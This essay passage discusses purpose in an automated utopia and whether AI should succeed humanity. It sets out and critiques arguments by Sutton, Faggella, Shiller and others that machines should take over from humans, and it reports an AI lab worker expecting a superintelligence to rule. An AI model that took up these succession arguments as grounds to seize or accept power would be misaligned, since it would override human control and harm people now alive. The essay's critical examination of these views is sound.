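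Suits then imagined a world in which machines meet every need, and concluded that playing games would be the only thing left to do. These games would include much of what people now call work. One of his utopians builds houses by hand, although anyone can have a house on request. Another investigates scientific questions whose answers are already in the computers, much as someone doing a crossword avoids looking at the solution. Both are playing games because they have chosen unnecessary obstacles. Suits thought this made games the ideal of existence, since they are what people would do if they never had to do anything.

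Bernard Suits was less sure that people could bear to know their lives were only games. His hero, the Grasshopper, has a vision in which the utopians decide that such a life is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that the old scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the computers.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher asks how much of the value of achievement would survive automation. A result is someone's achievement only if it is difficult and comes about through that person's own skill and effort. A doctor who signs off a machine's correct diagnosis has achieved very little, however much it helps the patient. Danaher considers two responses: people could merge with machines to keep up, or they could turn to games and virtual worlds, which he prefers.

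The argument for games is that the difficulty and skill are real even when the result is trivial. A chess player who finds a brilliant sacrifice has done something hard, however well computers play. But a surgeon who saves a child has also done something that matters to someone else. Games can replace the difficulty of the surgeon's work but not its benefit to others. Only Bostrom's last answer offers anything like that benefit, and a grandmother's pleasure in Anna's Italian matters far less than a child's life.

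### Chess and Go after the machines

Chess players have lived with better machines for nearly three decades, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The game is more popular than ever. Chess.com, the largest site for playing it, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, and the growth owed a lot to the pandemic and a hit television series about a chess prodigy, but unbeatable programs clearly didn't put people off playing. Few players watch computers play each other, and they treat a player who secretly consults a program as a cheat. Suits would have expected this, because the cheat, like a climber who takes a helicopter to the summit, skips the challenge that makes the activity a game.

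Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016, retired in November 2019. He said that even if he became the best player again, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He was 36, an age at which most top Go players are past their peak, so AI may not have been the only reason.

Lee described the loss more fully in August 2026, in The Financial News' *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생*. He had learned Go as an art with no right answers, and then AI produced what amounted to an answer sheet. He had hoped to show other players new directions, and saw no point in continuing once everyone, including him, had to follow the machine. He has since written books, designed board games and taught at a university, but says he is still looking for his main pursuit. He laughed as he called himself the first person to lose his job to AI, and said he would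 play the match again.

Other Go players followed the machine and improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all within the first 60 moves of a game. To measure the quality of each move, they used a superhuman program called KataGo to simulate 10,000 ways the game might continue. They then compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's best move. The quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

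Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues found the move in each game at which the sequence first differed from every earlier game on record. For decades that point had been moving later as the stock of known openings grew, but after AlphaGo it jumped earlier. Novel moves also improved in quality. Before AlphaGo, they scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar moves on the study's index of quality. Familiar moves then improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which almost closed the gap.

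Some of this must be imitation, since about 40% of moves matched the program's first choice. But the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, though by then nearly every game has reached a new position that nobody could have memorised. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's recommended line. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but it is hard to think of another cause that fits both the timing and the size of the change.

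So the machines made professionals better at Go but took away what Lee valued most about it. In March 2026, Lee said that AI was leading people past their limits, and also that he could no longer question its moves, which he called close to divine (김, 2026, *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”*). That same month he tested a Go program that AI agents had built in about 20 minutes from a conversation, and thought it stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. He told the audience that every human move carries a player's personality and emotions, and that "the human game can continue" (The Korea Herald, *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*).

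Chess and Go are probably too encouraging as guides to a world where machines do everything better. Because they are games, players lost little of practical value when computers overtook them, whereas a surgeon whose patients did better with a machine could hardly keep operating for enjoyment. Players who want to improve still have to study, because nobody can download skill at Go. Lee could move on to books and teaching, where people could still contribute, but in a state of deep redundancy no such field would remain. Everyone who plays chess today also has other things to do, including jobs and families that need them, and a hobby they enjoy at weekends might not be enough to give purpose to a whole life.

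The cases may be too discouraging, because Lee had built his life around being the best at something, and most people never do. The millions of amateurs who were never going to be the best seem hardly to have minded when computers overtook the top players.

### Are invented purposes hollow?

Anna could give up her exam tomorrow without making anything worse. Many people would therefore call it a pretend purpose, and Bostrom largely agrees. He told Clearer Thinking that goals of this kind are fake in some sense, so he adds purposes that come from other people.

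In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander also finds some of those a little gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, giving the friend someone to save from sadness. Bostrom concedes that the bare two-person version is "a bit hokey" but thinks subtler ones are everywhere. His interviewer suggested a wedding speech. A couple might be disappointed to learn that their friend had left it entirely to an AI, even if the speech was very good.

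These cases differ in whether the other person has a reason for the wish besides giving someone a purpose. The grandmother's wish comes from her own life, while the Everest pledge exists only to create a task. People would probably keep having wishes like hers for as long as they care who did a thing and why, but it is less clear that there would be enough of these wishes to fill everyone's time.

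Raising children is the largest such purpose most people have. Bostrom defends it in the interview with Bi, although his remark about DIY parenting seems to threaten it. He says that if a robot secretly replaced a parent and nobody noticed, something of value would still be lost, because the relationship was between that parent and that child. Parents already act on this belief when they don't hand their children over to the most gifted teachers and carers they can find, and hardly anyone thinks they should. A machine could advise parents instead of replacing them, which would prevent most of the harm without ending the relationship.

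Alexander doubts that even sport would last. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she would lift in two years, and a championship would only confirm the forecast. This is a problem for elite contests of strength, but it matters less for ordinary competitors, since most marathon runners already know that they will lose and roughly how long they will take. Alexander likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without rescue, where a climber who fell would really die, but he asks what should happen if someone lying in a crevasse shouts that they have changed their mind.

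Agatonović (2025) makes a different criticism of Bostrom, arguing that he overlooks the meaning work itself gives to life, since people have traditionally realised themselves through work. Suits's housebuilder is a partial reply, because he still has the craft, the effort and the finished house, although nobody needs the house. People disagree about whether that spoils the work.

Philosophers have a version of the same dispute. On Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, as Hammerton explains it, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and people couldn't do that if machines had made them wholly redundant. Bostrom accepts that lives in his utopia would fail this test, but he asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people would have far more opportunity to do than now. On his own theory, a life has meaning if it has a purpose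 that takes up much of it and reaches beyond everyday concerns.

Hammerton finds the theory plausible but says Bostrom never defends it properly against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for any shortage of meaning. Hammerton's more damaging complaint is that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, so nobody can say whether the exchange would be worth it. Bostrom's answer, so far as he has one, is that he never meant to prove a thesis. He told Clearer Thinking that he wrote the book to prepare whoever eventually has to decide what kind of future to aim for. That is a reasonable purpose, but it doesn't resolve Hammerton's complaint.

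### Would people stay the same?

Everything so far assumes that the people in utopia are much like us. Ginevra Davis calls this a fantasy in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*. She argues that people who could alter their bodies, feelings and desires at will would change, and would want to. Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, thinks Bostrom has asked what today's Western academics would like, and that the book offers little to anyone who cares about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. The academics' values hardly existed a few centuries ago, so they are unlikely to prevail in the distant future.

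The question of purpose becomes stranger if minds can rewrite themselves. Bostrom discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has altered his own mind to find making table legs thrilling and has 162,329 of them in his warehouse. Peer feels no lack of purpose. Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong with his life must believe that a purpose can be bad for a person who is perfectly satisfied with it.

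Bostrom accepts much of this. He says that a good life in such a world would be very different from a familiar human one, and that people might have to give up or rethink some of their present values. According to Cuthbertson, he also advises asking "What is the optimal trajectory?" rather than which final state is best. People might change slowly, and put off learning the answers to great questions so that they have something left to discover. He told Bi that ignorance could become scarce, like a vintage champagne saved for a special occasion.

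Hanson's objection is strong against anyone who claims to know what people will want in a million years, but it has less force for the period just after machines overtake us, when the people choosing would still be much like us. Their first choices would also affect what they later became. If Anna edited away her wish to be useful, she would no longer miss being useful, so she would need to decide beforehand whether she wanted to become someone who didn't miss it.

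## Should machines be allowed to succeed humanity?

Most hopeful accounts of life after superintelligence keep people at the centre, with machines working for them. A few scientists and philosophers think machines should instead succeed humans as the main inhabitants and rulers of the future. Supporters of succession usually picture something more like children taking over from their parents than a conquest.

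### Mind children and worthy successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared intelligent machines to humanity's children in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots as intelligent as people to be common within fifty years. He thought people would benefit from their work for a while, but that the robots would eventually go their own way and humanity would fade like an ageing parent. This didn't distress him, because he thought the machines would carry human culture forward and remember almost everything about us.

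Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called succession inevitable for four reasons: nobody can decide for humanity as a whole how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. Sutton regards succession as one of the great stages of the universe, comparable to the appearance of stars, planets and life. He argues that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of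 adventure".

Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and wise that they would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. It would have to be conscious and able to keep discovering new kinds of value. About 100 people came to his 2025 symposium in San Francisco, according to a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted in part. He held another in New York that September. Samuel (2026) reports in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* that when a speaker there suggested AI could remain just a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella considers the present race to build AGI reckless.

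### Shiller's argument

The most careful case comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It has five premises:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out ageing, cruelty and impossible desires, so these minds could have much better lives than humans do.
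3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would do more good if they supported artificial minds.
4. When we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity could make way for the machines at a comparatively small cost to itself.

Shiller concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction by having fewer children, or none. He rules out force and suicide. The last humans would have the machines for company. He calls this course the "good and decent thing" to do but leaves open whether it is a duty.

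Shiller defends the fourth premise with the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by overheating the planet. Yet such a policy would change who met whom and which children were born, so people in the hotter world couldn't complain that they would otherwise have had better lives, because without the policy they would not have existed. So the wrong must be in choosing a worse future over a better one. If so, Shiller argues, we have a similar reason to choose a much better future if doing so requires little sacrifice.

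Faggella shares the first two premises. According to Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Faggella also thinks people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Moravec and Sutton agree that machines will surpass us, but they mainly make predictions and don't need premises about scarce resources or duties to future generations.

Shiller thinks improving humans instead of replacing them would probably be harder than designing a good mind from scratch, because human minds evolved for survival. That was a guess in 2017, and AI has since advanced much faster than medicine. He also argues that replacing humans need not make the world less varied, since machines could differ from one another far more than people do, and a few small human communities could remain.

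The third premise is weaker than it looks. Machines able to live in space could leave the Earth to humans and give up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so they would gain almost nothing from human extinction, even by Shiller's standard. His argument is stronger while machines and people still have to share the Earth.

The fifth premise conflicts with his ban on force. If even 1% of people went on having large families, their descendants would soon outnumber everyone who had stopped, so humanity would die out voluntarily only if nearly everyone agreed in every generation. An end to ageing would make the process much slower, since the last generation would die only from accidents, violence and illness.

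### Inevitable, acceptable or desirable?

Supporters of succession tend to conflate three claims: that it will happen, that it would be acceptable if the successors were good enough, and that people should bring it about. Each needs its own argument. Inevitability would not make succession good, just as it has never made death from old age good. If succession can't be stopped, nobody needs to help bring it about. A person could welcome an ideal successor while doing everything possible to stop the ones that companies are likely to build.

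Sutton's four steps support only the prediction, and they leave room for doubt. Countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government, although AI offers a far greater advantage to anyone who breaks an agreement. Intelligence also doesn't always bring power.

Patel accepted all four steps but not the optimistic conclusion. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. But voluntary change is hard to reconcile with his view that succession will happen whether or not people agree to it.

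In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants because they inherit our culture. He offers this as a reason to find succession acceptable, since evolution makes creatures wary of rivals but indulgent towards their descendants. But by his definition a novel is also a descendant of its author, so the word is too broad to settle what anyone owes to a machine. Natural selection may explain why parents indulge their children, but that doesn't establish whom they ought to indulge.

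Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, suspects that the idea that machines should succeed humanity spreads partly because it is comforting. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that people who build a technology they believe could end humanity can relieve the mental strain by deciding that this end would be good. This may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Humans also have a motive for believing that nothing should replace them.

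### Protector or successor?

People can draw either hope or despair from the same facts about machines. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show. They broke each argument into its premises and grouped the arguments by the question they addressed. On whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor, they found 20 optimistic arguments and 16 pessimistic ones.

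Five speakers made the most common optimistic argument, that superintelligence could save people from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Six made the most common pessimistic one, that AI would make humans obsolete and take over as the dominant species.

Speakers on both sides said that machines could survive disasters and journeys through space that would kill people, because machines can repair themselves and hibernate. Four speakers found this hopeful, because machines could carry life and the human legacy beyond the Earth even if biological humans died. Two found it bleak, because the long-term future would belong to machines. These speakers seem to agree about what machines could do but disagree about whether humanity would count as having survived.

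That is a disagreement about values. Across all the arguments about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found that only 11% of the underlying disagreements concerned values, while about two-thirds concerned causes or forecasts. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196, so the extraction seems reliable. But Fridman chose the guests, and the counts are too small to show how common each opinion is among experts.

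### A Disneyland without children

Shiller's first premise rightly includes consciousness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilisation of economic and technological marvels with no conscious beings to benefit from them, which he compared to "a Disneyland without children". If unconscious machines replaced us, there would be no joy or love left, however many galaxies they settled. Sutton's version is the most exposed to this danger, since his four steps mention intelligence and power but not experience.

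Nobody knows whether any AI is conscious, and there is no accepted test. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues checked AI systems, now long out of date, for 14 features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They judged none of the systems a strong candidate for consciousness but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with those features.

An AI's reports about its own feelings are poor evidence that it has any, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing and its makers train it in how to answer such questions. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence inside the network. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best of them detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that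 models have some limited access to their own internal states, but a system could have such access without feeling anything.

Better AI won't necessarily settle whether machines can be conscious, because the main theories of consciousness disagree about what to look for. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information when it broadcasts that information to many specialised processes at once, which a computer program could do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, even while running a perfect emulation of a human brain. An experiment with 256 people, published in 2025, tested predictions from both theories and contradicted some from each. A superintelligence might find a better theory, but if it concluded that machines deserve to succeed humanity,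 people would have reason to be careful about accepting that conclusion from a machine.

Consciousness is also not enough to justify letting machines succeed us, because a conscious machine could be miserable. Employers might run billions of copies that work without rest, or natural selection among machines might favour anxiety over contentment. Nobody yet knows what makes a machine's life go well, or whether switching off one copy of a program harms the program if other copies keep running.

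Uncertainty about whether the machines would be conscious is a strong reason not to replace humanity, even for someone who accepts Shiller's values. Suppose a lasting human civilisation on Earth is worth 1, and a machine civilisation in space is worth 1,000 if its members are conscious and happy and 0 if they feel nothing. If each case is equally likely, replacing humanity has an average value of 500 but a 50% chance of leaving nothing of value. Keeping humans on Earth alongside the machine civilisation has an average value of 501 and a minimum of 1.

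### What people now alive would lose

Hardly any of the eight billion people now alive have agreed to be replaced by machines. They would lose the most from a violent succession, including the centuries of life that an end to ageing might have given them. A machine that nobody builds loses nothing. Shiller would answer that future humans who are never born lose nothing either, and that we still care how future humans' lives go. But his principle applies only when people now alive would lose comparatively little. Many people want humanity to continue and would be dismayed to live in its last generations, so they may lose a lot even if nobody dies early.

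In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects replacing humanity with machines and suggests that "we could take a vote on that". Succession would probably lose. Even if it won, the majority could at most choose to share power or to have no children of their own, and they couldn't consent to anyone else's death.

Sutton says that most people have little influence over events anyway, including over who controls nuclear weapons. His episode of Faggella's podcast is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. But having little power doesn't mean that people have agreed to give it up, and they can still protest, vote out a government or move abroad.

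Some people who work on AI seem resigned to losing that power. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule over everyone. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying.

A peaceful handover can't be taken for granted. At a 2023 event that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said there was virtually no record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But people hunted the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, for example, to extinction within about two centuries of arriving there.

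### The human prejudice

Bernard Williams, the philosopher who argued that an endless life would be tedious, defended loyalty to one's own species in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He argued that people value things from a human point of view, the only one they have, and don't need to prove that humans are superior before caring about them especially. In his view, "it's a human being" is a complete answer to the question of why you rescued a stranger. Critics of such loyalty often assume that it is justified only if humans are more important to the universe than other beings are. Williams replied that nothing is important to the universe, because it has no point of view.

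Williams imagined aliens, wiser and fairer than we are, who concluded after careful thought that the world would be better without us. Some humans might be persuaded and offer to help. Williams thought the proper question to ask those humans was which side they were on.

This is almost the opposite of Sutton's advice to step outside the human perspective and take the universe's. But supporters of succession can make their case without taking the universe's perspective, by arguing that a machine's happiness would matter to the machine, just as ours does to us.

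Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex, and Williams's question would indeed sound ugly from a racist. Williams's answer was that racists seldom offer race alone as their reason, but falsely claim that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous. This answer doesn't fully work, because a racist who admitted he had no reason beyond loyalty to his own race would still be wrong to mistreat anyone.

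Whether loyalty is a prejudice depends on what people use it to justify. Parents may feed their own child before a stranger's, but they may not steal food from the stranger's child. A small nation that refuses to give up its land to a larger and happier one isn't claiming that its people are worth more. Likewise, humans could accept that machines' feelings count fully and still refuse to die out for their sake.

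It would be different if people created machines that could suffer and then kept them as slaves because they weren't human. That would closely resemble racism, and loyalty would not excuse it. Sutton argued in 2023 that it would be wrong to treat powerful AIs as slaves and that some should be more like citizens, though he didn't mean the software in self-driving cars.

Despite the comparison with racism, Williams's argument still gives humans a reason not to step aside, but it can't justify ignoring the interests of conscious machines. It also has a limit even in self-defence. If humanity could continue only by killing a trillion happy machines that had done nothing wrong, which side someone was on would not be enough to decide whether to kill them.

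### Sharing the future

If everyone's welfare counted equally, machines could have a claim to nearly everything. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some artificial minds might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, and that there could be vastly more of them. Someone who wanted only to maximise total welfare would then give humans nothing.

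Their compromise is to give such minds 99.99% of all resources and humans the other 0.01%. This would produce almost as much total welfare as giving the machines everything. Humans would still be enormously wealthy, since 0.01% of the 20 billion galaxies within reach is two million galaxies. The arrangement suits almost any view of whose interests count most, but humans would need some assurance that the machines would keep to it after humans had lost the power to enforce it.

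The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a similar division in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. AIs would make most of the important decisions, while humans kept the resources nearby and had a say in the choices they cared about most. The AIs would first have to show that they had no hidden motives, could reason well about ethics and change their minds, and had done well in smaller tasks such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that, if there are objective moral truths for the AIs to find, a future guided by such AIs could be at least 100 times as valuable as one not guided by any considered moral view.

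The guess depends on the AIs being good at finding moral truths. They learned ethics from human writing, so they may share human mistakes, and people would have trouble telling a moral discovery from a new error. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests giving digital minds political rights, so that they would come to make most decisions through their numbers, while staying within the liberal tradition. This would need strict rules about copying, because a company could otherwise quickly outvote humanity by copying one loyal mind ten billion times.

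John Danaher sees artificial minds as an addition to the human family. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he argues that making them could give more meaning to the lives of people now alive, partly because human-like lives would continue after our own, which doesn't require humanity to die out.

People might also become the successors themselves. Sutton has said the goal is to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence (Amii, *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote*, 2022), and Moravec expected some people to move their minds into computers. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both ideas, argues that the difference between being replaced by AI and becoming the successors matters less than it seems. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but still want enhanced or uploaded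 versions of themselves to take over from biological humans.

The difference matters a good deal to people who choose to change, if they survive the process, which is doubtful for uploads. It matters less to people who prefer to stay as they are, because in either case they would live among much more powerful beings. The Amish have kept their way of life in the United States for about three centuries, but they depend on the willingness of a far more powerful society to leave them alone.
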